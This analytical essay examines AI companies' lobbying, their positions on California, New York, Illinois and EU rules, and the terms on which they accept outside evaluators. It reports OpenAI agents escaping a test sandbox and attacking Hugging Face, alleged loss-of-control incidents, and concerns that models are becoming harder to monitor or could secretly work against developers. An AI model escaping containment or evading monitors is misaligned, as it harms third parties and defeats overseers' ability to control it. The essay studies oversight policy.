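AI companies have lost some important fights. They failed to persuade Congress to ban state AI laws, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million, but in June the US government halted the launch of its model Fable over cybersecurity concerns, as PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reported. A government controlled by Anthropic would be very unlikely to have done this, though the US government might still be lenient towards other companies.

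Europe's exemption for open-source AI looks more like a success for industry. Google asked for open-source software to be excluded from the AI Act, and the final law exempts it with some exceptions. But many researchers and small developers also wanted an exemption, and the one in the law doesn't release the most powerful models from safety requirements.

New York's RAISE Act comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. In November 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's signature, Lau, Tolentino and Lennett described it as prohibiting the release of "high-risk models". The law that takes effect in January lets the company decide whether to release a model. The policy therefore moved in the industry's direction while industry donors were paying for a campaign against the bill's sponsor. But we lack evidence that the campaign or other lobbying caused the change, because the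 governor may simply have wanted a law closer to California's. The governor's drafts and correspondence with companies could help establish the cause. Someone alleging capture would also have to show that the prohibition would have served the public better.

AI companies have most clearly influenced the form of the laws, since legislators built on the companies' frameworks. Legislators may simply have been learning from what was available, because few other detailed examples existed at the time. It becomes a problem if officials also adopt the frameworks' gaps, such as the lack of a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. An official who learned about AI safety mainly from these documents might never think to ask for such a limit.

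## How have AI companies responded to binding rules?

OpenAI opposed California's first frontier AI bill, proposed a substitute for the second, and later asked the state to make the second bill stricter. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the first bill, but xAI signed only one chapter of the European Union's code. These positions don't closely match how cautious each company claims to be.

The table shows what each developer or its leader said publicly about five sets of rules. "Not established" means that the company's own position is unclear, not that the company was silent. Trade associations also lobbied on the state bills, so a company could let its association object without making a statement itself.

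| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Opposed: frontier safety is a federal matter | Asked for changes, then gave cautious approval | Objected, through Google | Opposed: bad for open-source models | Musk supported it: AI may endanger the public |
| SB 53, California | Asked the state to accept EU or federal commitments instead | Endorsed: it makes existing practices binding | Not established | Called it a positive step once it was law | Not established |
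| RAISE Act, New York | Welcomed it once signed, but wants a federal law | Worried about definitions and fines, then welcomed it | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| SB 315, Illinois | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| EU Code of Practice | Signed | Signed: it matches the company's values | Signed, with worries about copyright and trade secrets | Refused: legally uncertain and beyond the AI Act | Signed the safety chapter only |

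Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it applies to every provider in the European market. Meta declined to sign the Code, which is one way to show compliance with the Act, but it still has to comply. Companies have no such choice under the state laws. They can oppose a bill, but once it passes, they have to follow it or challenge it in court.

### Anthropic and California's two bills

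California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued those that didn't. In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It objected to officials prescribing safeguards before any harm had occurred, and wanted legislators to drop a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division. Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would write their own safety plans and would be liable if a catastrophe happened and their plan had been poor.

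Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, to oppose it. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security.

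Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The following year he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which KQED says was softened to overcome industry pushback.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the bill passed. The company approved of the bill's reliance on disclosure and contrasted this with the previous year's technical mandates. It also argued that without a law, companies would be increasingly tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This fits with Anthropic's policy of tying some of its safeguards to what rivals do, since a law is one way to hold them to the same standard.

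It is unclear which difference between the bills led Anthropic to move from conditional support for SB 1047 to endorsement of SB 53. SB 53 was cheaper to follow and closer to what Anthropic already did, and it left more decisions to the company. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 provide slightly better evidence. They mostly reduced the state's power and left the yearly audit in place, and Anthropic's view of the bill improved. But they also reduced the risk of being sued, so the company may have cared more about liability than about who had authority.

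### The substitute OpenAI proposed

OpenAI took a different approach to SB 53, California's second attempt. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025 without naming the bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

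A company that signs the Code still answers to the European Commission, which can fine it or take its model off the market. For the federal option, Lehane named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), which relies on voluntary agreements and can't fine anyone. Under that option, a developer could have met a binding duty in California by making an agreement with an agency that had no power to enforce it.

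Suppose following the EU Code costs a company $20 million a year and a separate Californian programme would cost another $5 million (both figures are invented). Under OpenAI's proposal, a company that already sells in Europe would save $5 million. A company that doesn't sell there could avoid both costs by signing an agreement in Washington. The proposal has a reasonable aim, to spare companies from proving the same thing twice, but it also has a large loophole.

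Lehane argued that states can't carry out reviews that need sensitive information and national security expertise. This is probably true of most states, but it is a better argument against states testing models themselves than against SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and report some incidents. He also compared inconsistent state rules to burdening California's aerospace industry during the Space Race, and warned that they would benefit Chinese companies.

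California accepted a small part of the idea. Its final law lets the state recognise an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but a developer can't meet all of the law's requirements by signing the EU Code. OpenAI then welcomed the law as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government.

### Meta, xAI and the European code

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company wouldn't sign the Code. He complained that it created legal uncertainty and contained measures going far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint is about authority. If elected legislators set the limits of a law, a company may reasonably object when the people writing the guidance go beyond those limits.

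Kaplan also argued that the Code would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European businesses that build on them. Meta was then the best-known American company giving away its model weights, and a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Some of the Code's safeguards would therefore have been harder for Meta to apply than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, though Kaplan's statement doesn't show how much this mattered.

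The Commission has said that providers who refuse to sign, as Meta did, may face more requests for information, because it has to find out in some other way how they comply. A lack of consultation probably doesn't explain Meta's refusal, since the drafters held separate workshops for model providers. Under Tyler's theory, a fair hearing should make people more willing to accept a rule they dislike, but it wasn't enough to get Meta to sign.

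xAI accepted the part of the Code that one might expect a reluctant company to avoid. Of the three chapters, it signed only the one on safety and security, which covers outside evaluation and serious incidents. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. It still has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

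Copyright rules affect what a company may train on, and so how much it pays for data. xAI may also have believed that safety rules protect people and copyright rules don't. In December 2025 it sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the summaries would expose trade secrets. The lawsuit makes it more likely that xAI was protecting its data, though it could have believed in safety as well.

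Google signed the whole Code despite similar worries. *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going*, an unsigned post from Controlplane Labs, also lists Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories. It points out that a company with a large compliance budget benefits when compliance is expensive for smaller rivals. That could explain why a large developer would sign, but not why Meta refused, since Meta was at least as rich as most of the others.

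### Compulsory audits

The five developers' positions on SB 315 would be a valuable test because it involves yearly audits, and an auditor can contradict a company's account of its own safety. Those positions aren't established, so the evidence has to come from companies' responses to other rules.

An earlier version of SB 53 also required outside audits. TechCrunch reported that legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill. It also reported that technology companies had fought such audits in other policy debates because they considered them too burdensome. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted the audits removed, and the company had given SB 1047 cautious approval while that bill still required them.

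OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in 2023 by proposing a federal licensing agency, mandatory safety tests and independent audits to the US Senate. A licensing agency could stop a company from releasing a model, which California can't do under SB 53. But a company risks little by supporting an agency that Congress may never create. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which included audits and seemed likely to pass, is better evidence of what the company would accept from a state.

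After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin of Encode told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and stronger duties to prevent a loss of control. Encode had sponsored the bill. A yearly audit could easily have missed the flaw that let the agents out, but it might have shown whether OpenAI monitored its models during internal tests, which had reportedly worried some of its employees.

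Some companies also want more say in what an auditor would check. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reported that leading developers were promoting industry-led safety standards as governments examined the hacking incidents. Under such standards, an outside auditor would still check the companies, but against the industry's own idea of acceptable risk.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

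The first dispute over conduct under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that rating, such as a model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that the company hadn't put them in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the alleged failure could be a breach of the law.

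In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that those safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

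The Midas Project replied that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have settled it before the release. Calvin read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Neither he nor the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, was neutral. Fortune had reported in 2025 that both had publicly criticised how OpenAI treated non-profits. Their reading is therefore worth checking against the documents, though their criticism of OpenAI doesn't make it wrong.

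OpenAI responded in opposite ways to uncertainty about two of GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence of High cyber capability. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three cyber tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule the capability out and took precautions. According to Nolan, OpenAI also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, concluded that the model hadn't shown the ability, and didn't apply the extra safeguards.

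This difference is more troubling than the ambiguous sentence. OpenAI needed evidence that the model was safe on cyber capability, but it proceeded on autonomy because it lacked evidence of danger. It may have had good reasons, since its substitute tests could have given a clear answer. But OpenAI also wrote in the system card that the model could take on "long-running tasks" and had shown "proficiency in autonomous operations" in the cyber tests. These phrases don't prove that the model could work alone for long periods, but they make the question less clear-cut than OpenAI suggested in its reply.

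The California attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating. According to Nolan, a violation could have cost OpenAI millions of dollars, and the model was part of the company's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. A fine of that size might seem small compared with what OpenAI would lose by releasing a coding model several weeks late.

The dispute returned in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again asking whether OpenAI had put the same kind of safeguard in place. The attack shows why a company's private judgement about autonomy matters to people outside the company, but it involved later models, so it can't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February.

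### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to California, partly because the law explicitly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, KQED explained. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

In August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor their models for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

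OpenAI's definition is narrow, but it would probably cover the Medicare incident, which the existing law seems to have missed. The request could therefore lead to a real improvement. It came after OpenAI's own failures (Fortune, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). By then the company needed better monitoring whatever California did, so a law requiring it would add little to OpenAI's costs and might add a lot to a competitor's.

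Under the four levels of acceptance, OpenAI's request seems to go beyond the rule, though asking for a stricter rule isn't the same as following one. OpenAI also already had strong reasons to adopt the duty it asked for. A request for yearly audits, or for a state power to stop a release, would have revealed more about its acceptance of oversight.

### The Commission's questions

Before European officials could compel answers, they dealt with the companies informally. In May 2026 a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI was proactively offering access, while talks with Anthropic were going well but hadn't reached that stage, KFGO reported. Officials confirmed on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

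Two days later the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office sent its first formal requests later in August, and on 1 September the Commission said that more than 30 companies had received them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such a request is a preliminary step and doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a breach.

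The requests to the largest developers covered how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in November that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. The public does not know how good the answers were.

Press accounts differ on when the Commission began asking about the incidents themselves. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of both companies in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarised that report as saying the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Virkkunen's November account, the Commission sent its specific questions about the incidents only on 6 November. The October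 reports may have described the earlier, broader requests, since she listed much the same subjects both times.

The Commission sent its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had occurred, which models had behaved this way, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. No answers appear to have become public.

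A company that wanted to resist the AI Act could reasonably argue, as some lawyers believe, that it covers models on the market but not models that are still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed that the rules don't apply during testing. The official added that they do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, though a court could disagree.

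Neither company is known to have used this argument to refuse an answer. That is at least compliance on paper. Answering also does the companies less harm than a legal fight, which would bring bad publicity and might provoke the formal investigation that the Commission hasn't yet opened. But answering a question is much easier than changing a product, so the companies' cooperation so far is a poor guide to how they would respond if the Commission told them to withdraw a model.

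The Commission's approach could discourage companies from being open about incidents. Virkkunen said other companies had incidents too, but the November questions went to the two that had attracted the most attention, partly through their own disclosures. If openness mainly leads to more questions, a third company might keep quiet. Sending the same questions to every large developer would reduce this problem, although a small enforcement team would have more answers to read.

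### Three predictors

How a company resists binding rules should depend on whether it cares most about safety norms, authority, or cost. If norms matter most, it would resist rules that are far from its own practice. If authority matters most, it would resist any regulator that can overrule it, even if complying costs little. If cost matters most, it would resist expensive rules, whoever enforces them.

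| Case | Distance between norms | Who decides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warms to SB 1047 after the amendments | Partly fits: the bill moved towards its approach | Fits: the state lost power | Fits: less risk of lawsuits |
| Musk supports SB 1047 | Fits his stated views | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit, unless rivals would suffer more |
| OpenAI offers the EU Code as a substitute for state rules | Fits poorly: SB 53 was closer to its practice | Doesn't fit: the Commission has more power | Fits: it had to follow EU law anyway |
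| Meta refuses the Code | Unclear | Fits one of its stated reasons | Fits, if open models made compliance harder |
| xAI signs only the safety chapter | Fits its stated reasons | Doesn't fit | Fits, if training data was the main worry |
| OpenAI's alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex | Doesn't fit: it wrote the rule | Doesn't fit: it made the decision | Fits, if the allegation is correct |

Cost is the explanation that fits the most cases, but it is also easy to fit after the fact, because nearly every rule costs something and a critic can usually find an expense that would explain a company's position. None of the companies published an estimate of what these rules would cost it. The table would be much better evidence if each had done so before taking a position.

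OpenAI's 2025 letter is the strongest evidence against the theory that companies mainly care about who decides. OpenAI preferred its existing obligations in Europe, where the regulator has the strongest powers, to new ones in California, which leaves release decisions to developers. A company guarding its authority might be expected to prefer California. But OpenAI wasn't choosing freely between the two, because it couldn't escape European law without leaving the European market. It also offered a federal agreement as an alternative, which would not have reduced its authority.

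Cost does not easily explain why companies with similar products disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained very expensive models in 2024, and the bill would have imposed the same duties on both, but OpenAI opposed the amended version and Anthropic cautiously approved of it. The difference may come from their safety norms. It may also come from Anthropic's business, since a company that markets itself as the careful developer gains more from supporting a safety law.

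Musk's support for SB 1047 can't settle the matter either. In a post on X, he called supporting the bill a tough call and said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. xAI would have had to follow the law, so if cost were the only factor, he should have opposed it. However, he was in a bitter legal dispute with OpenAI, which had more to lose from the bill at the time. A post by an owner is also weaker evidence than what his company later did or didn't do to reduce risk.

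The six cases aren't independent, and several rest on a company's own explanation. They suggest that cost is the best single guide to whether a company resists a binding rule, and that norms help explain some differences between companies. They offer little support for the idea that companies resist outside authority for its own sake. But no regulator has yet told any of these five companies to withdraw a frontier model, which would test that idea far more severely than asking for a signature.

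### Did the law move towards the companies?

If most drivers in a town travel at 40 miles per hour, they might furiously oppose a limit of 20 but would probably praise a limit of 40 as sensible. Their approval of the higher limit would be very weak evidence that they were willing to slow down.

California built SB 53 on safety frameworks that the leading developers already had, and Anthropic gave this as a reason to support it. Legislators had also removed audit requirements that companies disliked, and New York dropped a ban on releasing high-risk models before its own law took effect. A developer that opposed the first version of a rule and accepted the last may not have changed its norms. If so, its acceptance did coincide with a small difference in norms, but legislators had reduced that difference by changing the rule.

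Making an existing practice compulsory can still constrain a company, because voluntary practices don't always last. Controlplane Labs cites a Stanford index in which AI companies' average transparency score fell from 58 to 41 in a year. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. A company that endorses SB 53 gives up the freedom to quietly ignore its own framework.

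Under SB 53, a developer can still rewrite its safety framework. Johnston said the law asks developers to adopt a voluntary plan, be honest about it and change it when necessary. If a safeguard becomes too expensive, a developer can publish a weaker framework and follow that instead. OpenAI could have avoided much of the February dispute by changing one sentence in its framework before it released the model.

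The best evidence would come from a rule that required something new and that legislators hadn't weakened to win the companies' support. Illinois's yearly audits might qualify if few developers have regular independent audits by 2028. But at the White House in September 2026, AI leaders promised independent external audits, and some companies may start them before the Illinois requirement begins. Their acceptance of the law would then be as hard to interpret as their acceptance of SB 53.

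## Which outside evaluators do AI companies accept, and on what terms?

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, more than a year before Illinois begins to require yearly audits. Some of these evaluators may publish criticism the company dislikes, but none can stop a release.

### Three kinds of evaluator

Government testers, such as the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, work for a public body. Third-party evaluators such as METR are private organisations that a developer invites in. Statutory auditors are also private, but the law requires the developer to let one in.

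| | Government testers | Evaluators the company chooses | Auditors the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them | The government staffs the institute; the company agrees to work with it | The company | Usually the company, from a licensed list under the main proposals |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The company, or the evaluator's donors | Usually the company |
| What they may see | Models before and after release | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the statute allows |
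| Who may publish | The institute; companies also summarise results | Depends on the contract | Depends on the statute |
| Can they stop a release? | No | No | Not in Illinois |

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American government's testers access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI seems to have given government and private testers similar access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that outside assessors of its o3 model, whom it named as the American and British government institutes and three private evaluators, had received early versions and the final release candidates.

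Statutory auditors have no track record yet because the Illinois audits don't start until 2028, so most of the evidence concerns evaluators the companies chose.

### The terms before September

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One contract required an evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated the evaluator's results as OpenAI's confidential information if they came from an unreleased model. Another let researchers publish results from a publicly available version without approval. OpenAI's control was therefore tightest before a release, when a warning would be most useful. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered to pay all assessors regardless of their findings, and some declined the money.

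A company can also limit an evaluation by allowing little time for it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine Astra before its release. It got four and had to reduce the scope of its work, according to WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The public knows about the four days only because SecureBio filled in the standard's disclosure form.

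Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told WFAE that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse terms it finds too restrictive, but the company can then release the model without its evaluation.

METR got better terms for its early 2026 study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it test their internal models and read the models' chains of thought. Each company could decide which pieces of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

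METR has also published an unfavourable review of a report by a company that gave it access. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating research. It let METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

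### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. The team was two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lacked good ways to understand what many agents were doing together, which was the team's main question.

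METR's *Featured Research* says METR takes no payment for such work, so OpenAI doesn't appear to have paid for the inquiry. METR's report, published on 26 August, covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

The inquiry gave the public an outside account of the attack, but OpenAI set the number of days and METR couldn't demand more. It also covered only one incident, and California's attorney general has since alleged that the attack was one of 80 showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator invited to study one incident can't count the others. The informal contact involved in such work also carries risks for staff, since Greenblatt's messages with OpenAI researchers became part of the dispute over the researchers' dismissal.

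OpenAI allowed more time for a later project, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own models. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI may be more generous with work that helps it fix a product than with work that explains a failure to the public. But the August inquiry was also more urgent, and a report in November would have been much less useful.

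### The dispute over editorial control

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

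As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks who were quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not seeking approval over the full text.

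The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to a rival. One proposal would bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Another would have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would protect secrets but could discourage staff from speaking frankly. Evaluators can also have security problems. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

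Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information because the same fact can be both. Suppose a company changes a model's design so that the model reasons more efficiently but writes down less of its reasoning. A competitor would like to copy the change, and an evaluator needs to know about it because it makes the model harder to monitor. If the company can redact the design, it can also hide this reason for concern from the evaluator.

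A columnist in Financial Express suggested letting companies correct errors and point out dangerous details, but having an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The report would still state the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement. Neither company is known to have accepted such a reviewer.

Companies can also exert control through the timing of publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but without a deadline the company could hold back a report until nobody cared about it.

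### What the companies have signed

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

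Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR has the top tier, and other evaluators have less freedom. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where SecureBio is now, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review.

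The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company, but a consultant without shares can still want to keep a large client.

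OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord. They cover different things:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
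- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For example, if an engineer said that somebody had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo couldn't report it if OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo found no other evidence. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

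These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

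Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but thought the company was walking back its September pledge. He considered Goodfire's role close to contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a future acquisition can influence an assessor even if the company isn't currently paying it.

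### How independent is METR?

METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a nonprofit evaluator, but the developers are seeking valuations of about $1 trillion, roughly 14,000 times as much. The hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $47 billion would take in $71 million in about 13 hours.

Donors pay METR's staff, so no AI company can end METR's work by cancelling a contract. METR still depends on companies for access, and it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

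Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's ties to AI companies disqualify it as a check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the authority of the state, while Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

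Gyges is right about authority, but the argument about friendship is weaker, since METR had by then published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic widened its access five months later. Kwak's work on bank regulators suggests a subtler danger, which is that METR's staff might report every fact honestly and still come to see the company's assumptions as normal because they share an office and a social life with people who hold them.

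### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Current practice reaches level 1 at best. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

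Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. Some of them work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits, though this doesn't make the distinctions less useful.

METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to level 2 than the August inquiry at OpenAI did, because its staff can look around the company without relying on a selection of logs. Even a level 2 audit would not prove that the company is honest, because METR might never find a dangerous test result that managers had kept out of the systems it can read. Evaluators who publish an audit should therefore state its level, much as SecureBio stated how many days it had.

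Brundage and colleagues also want an audit to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. A developer may change a model's safeguards a week after an auditor has approved them, and the old certificate could then mislead people more than no certificate would.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more formal system in 2023. In their "regulatory markets", the government would decide what safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these firms, which would compete to find better ways of checking AI. The government would supervise the firms and could take away their licences. Clark has an interest in the design because Anthropic would be a customer of these firms, though it would also be subject to compulsory oversight.

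The nonprofit Fathom has turned a similar idea into model legislation, which calls the private firms independent verification organisations. It backed California's SB 813, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed, but similar proposals are likely to return, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The 2025 draft of a related Californian bill, AB 1405, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report them for misconduct.

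Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers. Their certificates would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal officials.

A developer that voluntarily joins a scheme like SB 813 gets legal protection in return. Companies will accept a good deal of checking to avoid a multibillion-dollar lawsuit, so joining would be weak evidence of a developer's safety norms.

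### What went wrong at the rating agencies

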